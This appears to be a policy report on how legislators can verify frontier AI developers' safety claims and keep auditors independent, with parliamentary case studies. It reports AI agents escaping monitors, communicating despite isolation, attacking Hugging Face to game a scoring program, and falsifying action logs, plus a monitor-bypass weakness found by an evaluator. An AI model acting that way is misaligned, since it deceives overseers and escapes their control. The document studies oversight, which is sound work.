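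Instead of claiming that a model has no hidden aim, a developer can also claim that isolation and monitoring would stop the model from doing serious harm if it had one. A checker can test this by attacking the safeguards, or by telling a model to try to evade them. OpenAI ran the second kind of test and found that Astra could sometimes escape its internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. The results of such tests may be getting worse.

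Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let outside testers look inside the model with methods such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic test cases while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. People would still have far fewer answers to read, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of deception. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive, and outside verifiers seldom get the access these methods require.

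### METR's review of the July incident

Checkers cannot rerun an incident, so they have to work from records. The main example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the review of the Hugging Face break-in that Senator Hawley relied on.

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two originally planned. The company invited them back twice after their first drafts raised questions about how it had assembled the data and what was missing from it. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning.

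They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how that program worked.

The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, an agent had at some point made one command look like another, though only on a small scale. Even an honest company may hand over logs that its models have altered, so a checker should compare them with other records the models could not reach.

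OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions for the review. The scope excluded the company's own investigation, earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems and the company's planned fixes. A small fraction of the agents' communications was missing from the data. The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable.

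OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The reviewers state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

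The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. METR has since called for investigations that would show this. According to The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address that. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A committee could ask for both by set dates.

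### How much confidence an audit deserves

The institute and METR had very different access, so a legislator needs a way to compare their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit deserves. A dangerous model could still receive an audit at the highest level, because the levels don't measure the model's safety.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of auditing. At the first, which matches the best practice at the start of 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the second, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company, including its internal use of models. Auditors make progressively fewer assumptions at the third and fourth levels, and at the fourth they can rule out significant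 deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think the third and fourth are feasible yet.

The institute's Astra tests probably belong at the first level, since they examined one behaviour of one model. METR had some of the access needed for the second level, including internal transcripts and answers from staff, but it investigated a single incident within limits that OpenAI set. Neither was an audit of the company. No audit can yet rule out deception by a developer, so when a developer cites an "independent audit", a committee should ask which facts the auditors took on trust.

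### What the committee should receive

A checker's report to a committee should begin with the claim, in the developer's words and in the form the checker tested. For Astra, the tested form might be "In hacking exercises with an apparent internet connection, Astra attacks outside targets less often than Sol." Members can then see how much of the original claim the test covers.

The report should then identify exactly what the checker examined. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say a verification record should state the version, the conditions of use, the safeguards in place and anything left out of the review. They add that a finding about one version or setting should not automatically carry over to another. The access section should list what the checker received, what it asked for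 but did not get, who set the scope and who could remove passages.

The checker should report how it chose the scenarios, how many it used, and how many times it ran each. It should give results as counts, such as "4 of 49", because "8%" alone doesn't show members how small the sample was. If there were no failures, it should give the statistical upper bound on the failure rate. Next to the statistical range, it should describe the uncertainties that no range includes, such as whether the model recognised the test and which situations nobody tried. Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions stop holding, so the checker should list which changes to the model or its safeguards would invalidate the report.

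Finally, the checker should let the developer correct factual errors and should include any remaining disagreement in the report. In response to the Astra results, OpenAI could fairly say that the institute had switched off the classifiers and that no real system was at risk. The checker should print such a reply and say whether the dispute is about the counts, how realistic the tests were, or how much risk is acceptable. More testing can help settle the first two, but not the third.

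## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the technical checkers

A checker who reports that a model failed a test may lose a contract, a budget or a job over it. The risk depends on who chose the checker, who pays for the work and who can end it. The table compares the main kinds of checker in late 2026 and adds Britain's auditor general for contrast.

| Checker | Legal basis | Who appoints | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Power to publish | Who can remove |
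|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; part of the Cabinet Office | Government | Taxpayers, about £66m a year | None | By custom, as part of government | Government can move, shrink or close it |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No statute; part of the Commerce Department | Administration | Taxpayers, about $15m in 2026 | None | Administration stopped its model reports in June 2026 | Administration |
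| EU AI Office and scientific panel | AI Act (2024) | European Commission | EU budget | Yes, to documents and models | Commission decides | Commission; panel members serve renewable two-year terms |
| Licensed verifiers (California SB 813, Ohio HB 628, federal FRONTIER AI Act) | California's is law; the others are bills | An agency licenses them; clients normally choose | Normally the client | None in California or Ohio, where taking part is voluntary | Unclear | Licensing agency can withdraw the licence |
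| Auditors under Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Audit is compulsory; extent of access unclear | Unclear | Developer can hire another |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Company pledge and private agreement | Anthropic invited METR | METR's donors | Broad, while the agreement lasts | Yes, with limited redactions | No law stops Anthropic ending it |
| UK Comptroller and Auditor General | Statute | Crown, after a Commons vote | Parliament | Yes, to government papers | Yes | Both Houses of Parliament |

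### Checkers inside government

The British institute doesn't depend on developers for money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, describes it as the best-funded agency of its kind, with more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. However, the institute depends on ministers and needs developers' consent to test anything before release.

In July 2026, Prime Minister Burnham broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector, so the department promoting AI use in government also runs the body that might find a model unsafe. The institute has no statutory basis, so Burnham could move it without asking Parliament. When an MP asked a year earlier whether the government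 planned to give it statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

The lack of a right to access soon became a problem. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and the *Financial Times* reported that the company had given American organisations access but withheld the model from the institute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

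The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Burnham agreed AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Neither explained why the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, was more direct in a letter to Liam Byrne's committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

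Later that month *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Yet the institute had tested Astra before its release, so either OpenAI shared it after an American review or the policy was less strict than the official said. It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of such a request or for its own reasons.

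WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. If he meant the models that both companies launched on 22 September, the institute was still testing them almost three weeks after customers could use them. British taxpayers fund the institute, but the US government may now influence when it can start work.

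The American centre, usually called CAISI, has less money and even less protection. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The centre kept testing, but its work seems to have had little influence on the administration's decision that month to restrict exports of Anthropic's models.

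No statute sets out CAISI's duties. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. A House committee approved a bill that would put the centre's role into law and allow it up to $20 million in funding. If Congress adjourns without passing the bill, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

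The European Union has given its checker, the AI Office, much stronger powers. The office is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on these models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. Panel members must be independent of developers, but the Commission selects them and decides whether to renew their terms. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and wants Europe to have an AI industry, so it has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a national government.

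### When the developer hires the checker

Several American laws and bills rely on private checkers instead. Kalkar and colleagues describe their status in October 2026. California enacted SB 813 in September, which allows a state agency to designate qualified verifiers but does not require any developer to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Ohio's HB 628 would also create a voluntary licence for verifiers, which the state could revoke if one lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

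The federal FRONTIER AI Act would go further, requiring very large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department. Neither this bill nor Ohio's had passed by October, and both will lapse around the new year unless passed first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for compulsory rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the timing uncertain.

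Illinois has gone furthest in law. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. But the developer still "retains" the auditor, which normally means choosing and paying it, so even an auditor that owns no shares in the developer can depend on it for the next year's business.

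Private auditing has a central conflict of interest. The public wants an accurate report, but the client wants a favourable one and decides who gets the next contract. An auditor can please a client without lying by choosing easier tests, accepting a weak explanation or describing a failure as an opportunity for improvement. Kalkar and colleagues compare this conflict with that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another.

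The small number of frontier developers makes the conflict worse. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive the loss of one. If a specialist AI auditor earns equal fees from three developers and loses one over an adverse report, it loses a third of its income, and the other two may leave after reading the same report. Connecticut's pilot scheme for up to five verifiers adds a further temptation, because a company that passes can use the result to support its defence in civil cases.

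One remedy is for the checker to refuse the developer's money, as METR does by relying on donations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic has continued to work with METR, so an invited checker can criticise a developer and be invited back.

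Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, outside staff with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of such access that March. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors entirely. This weakness would have been hard to find from outside the company.

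Six METR employees started at Anthropic under the new arrangement in October. They can publish their assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only specified kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that if METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. These terms are better than those OpenAI gave METR for its review of the July incident.

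Anthropic compared its new evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Charnock and colleagues recommend terms agreed in advance, public reports at least every quarter, and a right to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government body. These measures would make it harder to dismiss evaluators quietly, but the company could still end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wanted.

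NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that developers have given METR access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research, so METR has more than money to lose. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the company's redactions limited how precisely it could explain the estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which may well be right. He also said the project was separate from the embedded team, so it does not test the October terms.

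Other partners have more ordinary commercial interests. In September Anthropic announced that it would work with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping its clients adopt Claude, so it benefits when those clients trust the model. Kalkar and colleagues would bar verifiers from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients.

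### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when a company stops choosing its auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state already required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

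The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the others with the old one. Under the new system, a lottery assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated the auditor's measurements at a random sample of plants, in visits called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

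Back-checks at plants under the old system showed how unreliable ordinary audits had been. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where an auditor would put a made-up number that had to look plausible.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. Their skill and character were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the incentives mattered.

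Pollution also fell at the plants in the new system, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with how widely emissions varied between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received honest readings. The trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

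Central payment should carry over well to frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that developers would have to pay into by law, with a separate administrator who chooses the verifier. A developer could object to a verifier because of a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. Verifiers would be paid for completing stages of the work, whatever they found. Payment into the fund has to be compulsory because there are so few developers that one might supply a large share of the money. Meta voluntarily funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to it.

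A lottery is harder to run. If only four organisations can audit a frontier model, and two are excluded because they recently worked for the developer, a developer that wants to influence the result has only two organisations to court. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool is small and that evaluators often share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with the staff they assess. A lottery can't remove these ties. Drawing a new auditor every year would also lose the knowledge of a company's systems that makes embedded evaluators useful. A longer assignment by a third party might be a reasonable compromise if the developer could not end it.

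Back-checks may be easier with AI in one respect, because there are so few developers that a second team could recheck part of every audit instead of a random sample of audits. It could rerun tests on the same version of the model if the developer had kept that version and its safeguards. But Gujarati auditors measured chimney emissions against a legal limit, and no such limit exists for most AI risks. Two honest teams could disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Back-checks would therefore work best for narrow facts, such as how many test runs failed.

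The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants. Britain's institute cannot punish developers, and under SB 813 a developer can decline an evaluation. More truthful audits would still inform customers and legislators, but they might not make developers behave better.

### An officer of parliament

The British Comptroller and Auditor General audits the government and is independent of it. The Crown appoints this official after a vote in the House of Commons. Under the National Audit Act 1983, the Prime Minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee to propose a candidate. That post is reserved for a member of the official Opposition, so the government and the Opposition each have a veto.

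The post lasts ten years and nobody can hold it twice, so the holder has no reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. Parliament added the fixed term in 2011, after Sir John Bourn spent twenty years in the job and left amid criticism of his travel and restaurant expenses. The Crown can dismiss the holder only if both Houses ask it to. This protects the holder from an angry minister, but it would also make a poor auditor hard to remove.

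Parliament also provides the money. The auditor's salary is a standing charge on public funds, so it does not need a yearly vote. The National Audit Office, which employs the staff, submits its budget to a commission of MPs that includes the chair of the Public Accounts Committee. The commission hears the Treasury's advice and then puts the budget to the Commons. The government could still use its majority to defeat the budget, but it would have to do so openly.

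The auditor decides what to investigate and has a legal right to the government papers reasonably needed for the work. Most Public Accounts Committee hearings start from one of the auditor's reports. This gives the committee an expert investigation that ministers can't edit, and gives the auditor a public hearing where senior officials have to answer for the findings. After a developer's audit, there may be no one responsible for checking what was done about the findings.

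The auditor could already examine the AI Security Institute. A report could establish which models the institute received before release, and what it asked for and was refused. The law forbids the auditor to question the merits of policy objectives, so ministers would still decide how much risk to accept.

The auditor would need much wider powers to test a developer's own claims. Its right to see documents covers government and some bodies that receive public money, so Anthropic could refuse to hand over its logs. Parliament could create a separate AI officer with a statutory right of access to developers. That officer would have to hire people whom developers pay very well. The officer would also have to work faster than auditors usually do, since Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. A cheaper option is to leave the testing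 with the institute and have the auditor report on whether ministers interfere with it.

### How independent bodies lose their independence

A legislature can close its own expert body. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives oversaw the office, with equal numbers from each party. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, they ended the office's funding, and it closed in September 1995.

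The office cost about $22 million a year, so closing it barely reduced federal spending. Its critics said its reports took too long and repeated work done elsewhere, and some Republicans resented the doubts it had raised about missile defence in the 1980s. The new majority also wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending. The balanced board had protected the office from capture by one party, but the board did not control the office's budget. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so its legal basis remains.

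Rivalry between legislators can also block the creation of a new body. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democratic leaders considered a select panel on AI for the next House, but that some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing inside American government departments, had more legal protection than the technology office. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without giving that notice, and cited only changing priorities. Eight sued, and in September a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

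Congress has given some officials stronger protection by allowing their dismissal only for specified failings. Members of the Federal Trade Commission have had this protection for over a century, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1935. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of those failings. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand by six votes to three while it considered the case, and at the hearing in December most of the justices seemed sympathetic to the President. Whatever the final judgment, the interim order kept Slaughter out of office during the litigation. Anyone designing a federal AI regulator should assume that a similar clause might fail to protect its head when a President tries to dismiss them.

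Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American financial auditors. Kalkar and colleagues also borrow from the board, mainly its compulsory fees. The fees free the board from yearly votes in Congress, but they haven't protected its members' jobs. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on removing them. The Securities and Exchange Commission dismissed the board's chair in 2021 under a Democratic president, and another chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the commission's Republican chairman.

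Congress could place an AI checker in its own branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the American equivalent of the National Audit Office. The head of the GAO serves for fifteen years, and the president can't dismiss them. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. Such an AI checker could investigate and publish, but it probably could not license verifiers or block a model's release, and Congress could still cut off its funding.

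## How protections for non-governing chairs have been weakened

A governing majority that dislikes an opposition chair can change the rule that reserves the post. It can also keep the rule but limit what the chair can do, which usually attracts less attention. Most of the known cases concern public accounts committees, because those are the chairs that rules usually reserve. Only Britain's 2026 reorganisation had anything to do with AI.

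### Changing who may hold the chair

Fiji's 2014 standing orders required the Public Accounts Committee to elect an opposition member as its chair. The committee had three government members and two from the opposition, and its chair was Biman Prasad, an economist who led the small National Federation Party.

Early in 2016 the Attorney General, Aiyaz Sayed-Khaiyum, proposed amendments that deleted this requirement. The local news site fijivillage reports that they also let committees replace their chairs every twelve months and stopped them from examining the merits of government policy. Petitions would reach a committee only if 40% of parliament agreed. The opposition leader, Ro Teimumu Kepa, asked the Speaker to take legal advice before the debate continued, but the Speaker said she did not need any. The opposition walked out, and the remaining MPs passed the amendments. The governing party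 held 32 of the 50 seats, so it would have won anyway. Prasad could not have voted, because his party was suspended in a dispute over the auditing of its accounts.

Sayed-Khaiyum gave two reasons. He pointed out that a government member chairs Australia's joint public accounts committee. But Australian governments usually lack a majority in the Senate, whose own committees can pursue matters the joint committee does not, and Fiji has no second chamber to do this. He also confirmed that the government was unhappy with how Prasad was running the committee. The new power to replace a chair after twelve months would have addressed that complaint, and Prasad's successor could still have come from the opposition.

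A government MP, Ashneel Sudhakar, took over the committee. In 2022 Prasad's party entered government in a coalition, and Prasad became finance minister. The chair of Public Accounts then went to Esrom Immanuel, an MP from the coalition's largest party, so the people who had lost out from the 2016 deletion now benefited from it.

In Jamaica, the opposition's claim to committee chairs rested on custom. Opposition MPs had chaired most of the committees that the House of Representatives appoints for each session since 2007, when Prime Minister Bruce Golding offered the arrangement. After winning 49 of the 63 seats in September 2020, the Jamaica Labour Party put its own members in charge of most of these committees. The opposition kept two chairs, both on financial committees. The government could make the change with its usual majority when the committees began work, without amending the standing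 orders.

The government had a practical case, since an opposition of 14 MPs would have struggled to fill so many posts and do the work well. But it took back the chairs of policy committees. A technology committee chair given to the opposition as a courtesy would have been among the first it took back.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, refused committee chairs to one party, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Parliamentary groups take turns choosing their proportional share of chairs, and committees had normally accepted each group's nominee. The AfD entered the Bundestag in 2017 and obtained three chairs, including that of the legal affairs committee for Stephan Brandner. In November 2019, after Brandner made a series of offensive posts, the committee voted 37 to 6 to remove him, the first time a Bundestag committee had removed its chair.

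After the 2021 election, the AfD was due to chair the committees on the interior, health and development. Members of the other groups insisted on secret ballots, and all three AfD candidates lost. The AfD took both disputes to the Federal Constitutional Court. It argued that allowing members to vote down its candidates made its entitlement to chairs depend on its opponents' goodwill. The other groups replied that a committee cannot work under a chair its members do not trust, and that nobody can oblige an MP to vote for a candidate.

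The court ruled against the AfD on 18 September 2024. It held that the constitution guarantees groups equal treatment in parliament's substantive work, such as a fair share of committee seats, but not a chair, which it regarded as a largely organisational post. Any right to a chair had to come from the Bundestag's own rules. Under those rules, committees "determine" their chairs, and the court found it reasonable to read this as allowing an election, which would not be free if its result were guaranteed.

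Deputy chairs from the Social Democrats and the Greens, both in government, then ran the interior and health committees. The 2025 election made the AfD the largest opposition group. Its candidates for chair lost in six committees, including the budget committee, whose chair by long custom goes to the largest opposition group.

The ruling applies to all parties, although many Germans think the AfD is a special case and the domestic intelligence agency's view of the party gives them grounds. Another majority could therefore rely on the ruling to refuse a moderate opposition's candidates. The British rule for Public Accounts is safer in this respect, because MPs can pick the mildest Opposition candidate but cannot reject them all.

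### Adding government members to the committee

In April 2026, Canada's government changed the balance of members on parliamentary committees but kept the standing orders' rule that reserves three committee chairs for the Official Opposition. The Liberals had won the 2025 election without a majority, so opposition members together could outvote them in committee. Floor-crossings and by-elections then gave the Liberals a majority in the House. On 27 April, after voting to cut short the debate, they used it to pass a motion that gave them a majority on committees too.

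The speeches are in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #111 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session*. Kevin Lamoureux, speaking for the government, called the matter "very simple" and said that a party with a majority in the House gets a majority on House committees, as every previous majority government had. The government's House leader, Steven MacKinnon, likewise said the change merely reflected the parties' strength in the House.

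Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs only in Quebec, objected to how the government had gained its majority. Andrew Lawton, a Conservative, said voters had chosen a minority Parliament and that the Prime Minister had then sent ministers to recruit opposition MPs. "If the government can manufacture a majority at will, scrutiny is merely choreography," he said. Elizabeth May of the Greens, who also opposed the motion, thought floor-crossing was not unusual, but she knew of no earlier attempt to recruit MPs to turn a minority into a majority.

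The government was right that Canadian governments with a majority in the House have normally had a majority on committees, including those with reserved chairs. The dispute over floor-crossing is about whether an MP who changes party should have to face a by-election, and committee rules are a poor way to settle that.

The rejection of a Conservative amendment is harder to defend. The amendment would have kept the existing balance on the committees that watch the government, including those on ethics and government operations, and given the Liberals a majority on the others. The oversight committees do not handle bills, so the Liberals could have passed their legislation without controlling them. Lawton said that Liberal members of the ethics committee had been filibustering, or talking at length to prevent a vote, so that the finance minister would not have to testify about alleged conflicts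 of interest. A government with a majority on the committee can end such a dispute in one vote.

The change may matter less when the witness is a foreign company. The ethics committee that summoned Mark Zuckerberg in 2019 had an opposition chair and a Liberal majority, and its Liberal members had no reason to protect Facebook. They might be much less willing to summon a developer whose model a Liberal minister had bought.

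Britain's Conservatives made a bolder change in 2017. They had just lost their majority in the House of Commons, but on 12 September MPs voted 320 to 301 to give them one on the committees that examine bills. The Conservatives said this was the only way to pass legislation without constant delay. Labour called it a power grab, with some reason, since the committees no longer reflected the makeup of the House. Select committees kept their proportional membership. The British government therefore accepted a distinction between passing laws and scrutinising ministers that Canada's Liberals refused to make.

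### Choosing what the chair may investigate

In the Canadian province of Nova Scotia, the Public Accounts Committee under Stephen McNeil's Liberal government had an opposition chair, the Progressive Conservative Allan MacMaster. The committee had met weekly, and opposition members had used it to question officials about whatever was in the news. In 2018 the Liberals on the committee used their majority to restrict it to subjects the auditor general had already reported on. The committee also began meeting monthly.

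The Liberals said that this brought Nova Scotia into line with good practice elsewhere. The argument was reasonable, since public accounts committees do their best work when an expert has already established the facts, as the auditor usually has in Britain. But the British committee chooses to work this way and can take up other subjects. Nova Scotia's opposition complained that the government had taken away the only regular hearing where they could raise a problem before the auditor did.

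MacMaster kept his post and his right to preside. The restriction mainly caused delay, because an auditor may take a year or more to reach a subject and report on it. If a similar rule had bound a committee on AI, an opposition chair could not have called OpenAI to testify about the July break-in until an auditor had finished investigating it, and no auditor had yet begun.

### Finding an opponent who is not one

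The Speaker of the West Bengal assembly, in eastern India, appoints the chair of its Public Accounts Committee and by convention chooses someone from the opposition. After the May 2021 state election, the opposition was the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India nationally. The party wanted Ashok Lahiri, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, as chair.

On 9 July the Speaker appointed Mukul Roy instead. Roy had won his seat for the BJP, but four weeks earlier he had publicly rejoined the Trinamool Congress, the state's governing party, at an event with its leader. He had not resigned his seat, so the assembly's records still listed him as a BJP member. The chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, relied on those records when she said that a BJP member was entitled to stand. There was no vote on the appointment.

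BJP members walked out, and eight of them resigned as chairs of other committees in protest, which left the opposition with fewer chairs. The party also asked the Speaker to disqualify Roy under India's law against defection. The Speaker, who had appointed him, decided there was not enough proof that he had changed sides. Roy resigned as chair in 2022, citing his health, and the Speaker replaced him with Krishna Kalyani, who had also won for the BJP and then moved to Trinamool. The Calcutta High Court disqualified Roy from the assembly in November 2025, more than three years after he left the committee.

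The appointment complied with the wording of the convention. The national Speaker was accused of something similar in 1989 for giving the chair to P. Kolandaivelu, but Kolandaivelu at least belonged to a separate party. If the person who appoints the chair also decides who counts as an opposition member, the convention depends entirely on that person's good faith.

### Rejecting the chair's report

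India's national Public Accounts Committee did not adopt its chair's draft report in 2011, and he could do little about it. The chair, Murli Manohar Joshi of the BJP, then in opposition, had led an inquiry into the 2008 sale of mobile phone spectrum. The national auditor had estimated that selling the licences too cheaply might have cost the state as much as 1.76 trillion rupees, about $39 billion at the time. Joshi's draft criticised the telecoms minister, the Prime Minister's office and the former finance minister, P. Chidambaram.

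When the committee met on 28 April, two days before its term ended, 11 of its 21 members opposed the draft. Nine of them belonged to the governing coalition. The other two came from regional parties that supported the government in votes without joining it, and their votes gave the opponents a majority. Joshi adjourned the meeting and left. The 11 stayed, elected the Congress member Saifuddin Soz to preside in his place, and voted to reject the draft.

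Government members said that Joshi had written the report to damage the Prime Minister, that newspapers had it before they did, and that he had given them too little time to read it. Joshi said that he had already closed the meeting, so the vote was invalid. He sent his draft to the Speaker, who returned it. Because Indian financial committees do not allow dissenting reports, neither side could publish its version as the committee's work.

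It is hard to say which side deserved to win. In 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences and called the way the government had issued them arbitrary, which supported much of the criticism. But in 2017 a trial court acquitted everyone accused of corruption over the sale. If the committee had been able to publish both a majority and a minority text, the public would have had both arguments six years before the acquittals.

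Rejecting the draft did not keep it secret, because it had already leaked. But the committee could no longer make a formal finding, and the government never had to respond to one.

### Creating a second committee

The spectrum dispute also shows how a second committee can displace the first. The BJP itself had demanded a joint committee of both houses, and blocked most of a parliamentary session in late 2010 to get one. The government gave way early in 2011. The new committee had a Congress chair, P. C. Chacko, and government members soon argued that Joshi should leave the subject to it. In September 2013 Chacko's committee voted 16 to 11 to adopt a report that cleared the Prime Minister and Chidambaram and put most of the blame on the former telecoms minister.

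The BJP had wanted a joint committee because it expected one to have more authority and wider powers. The party appears to have given too little weight to who would chair it. MPs who demand a special committee on AI could make the same mistake if an opposition chair is already asking good questions on another committee.

In 2019, the assembly of Pakistan's Punjab province similarly added a second public accounts committee, chaired by Yawar Abbas Bukhari of the governing party, alongside the one whose chair was meant for the opposition. This was reasonable in some respects, because the opposition had governed Punjab for the decade until 2018, so its chair would otherwise have reviewed their own party's accounts, and Pakistani committees had large backlogs of audit reports. Whether it was fair depended on who divided the work between the two committees, and it is less clear how they divided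 it.

### Britain's science ministry and the AI Security Institute

The British government's 2026 reorganisation moved responsibility for overseeing the AI Security Institute as a side effect, although no minister tried to remove an opposition chair that year.

Until July the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Commons committee that scrutinised the department also covered the institute. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, was a Labour MP under a Labour government. When Burnham broke up the department, he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, and much of the rest to the merged business department.

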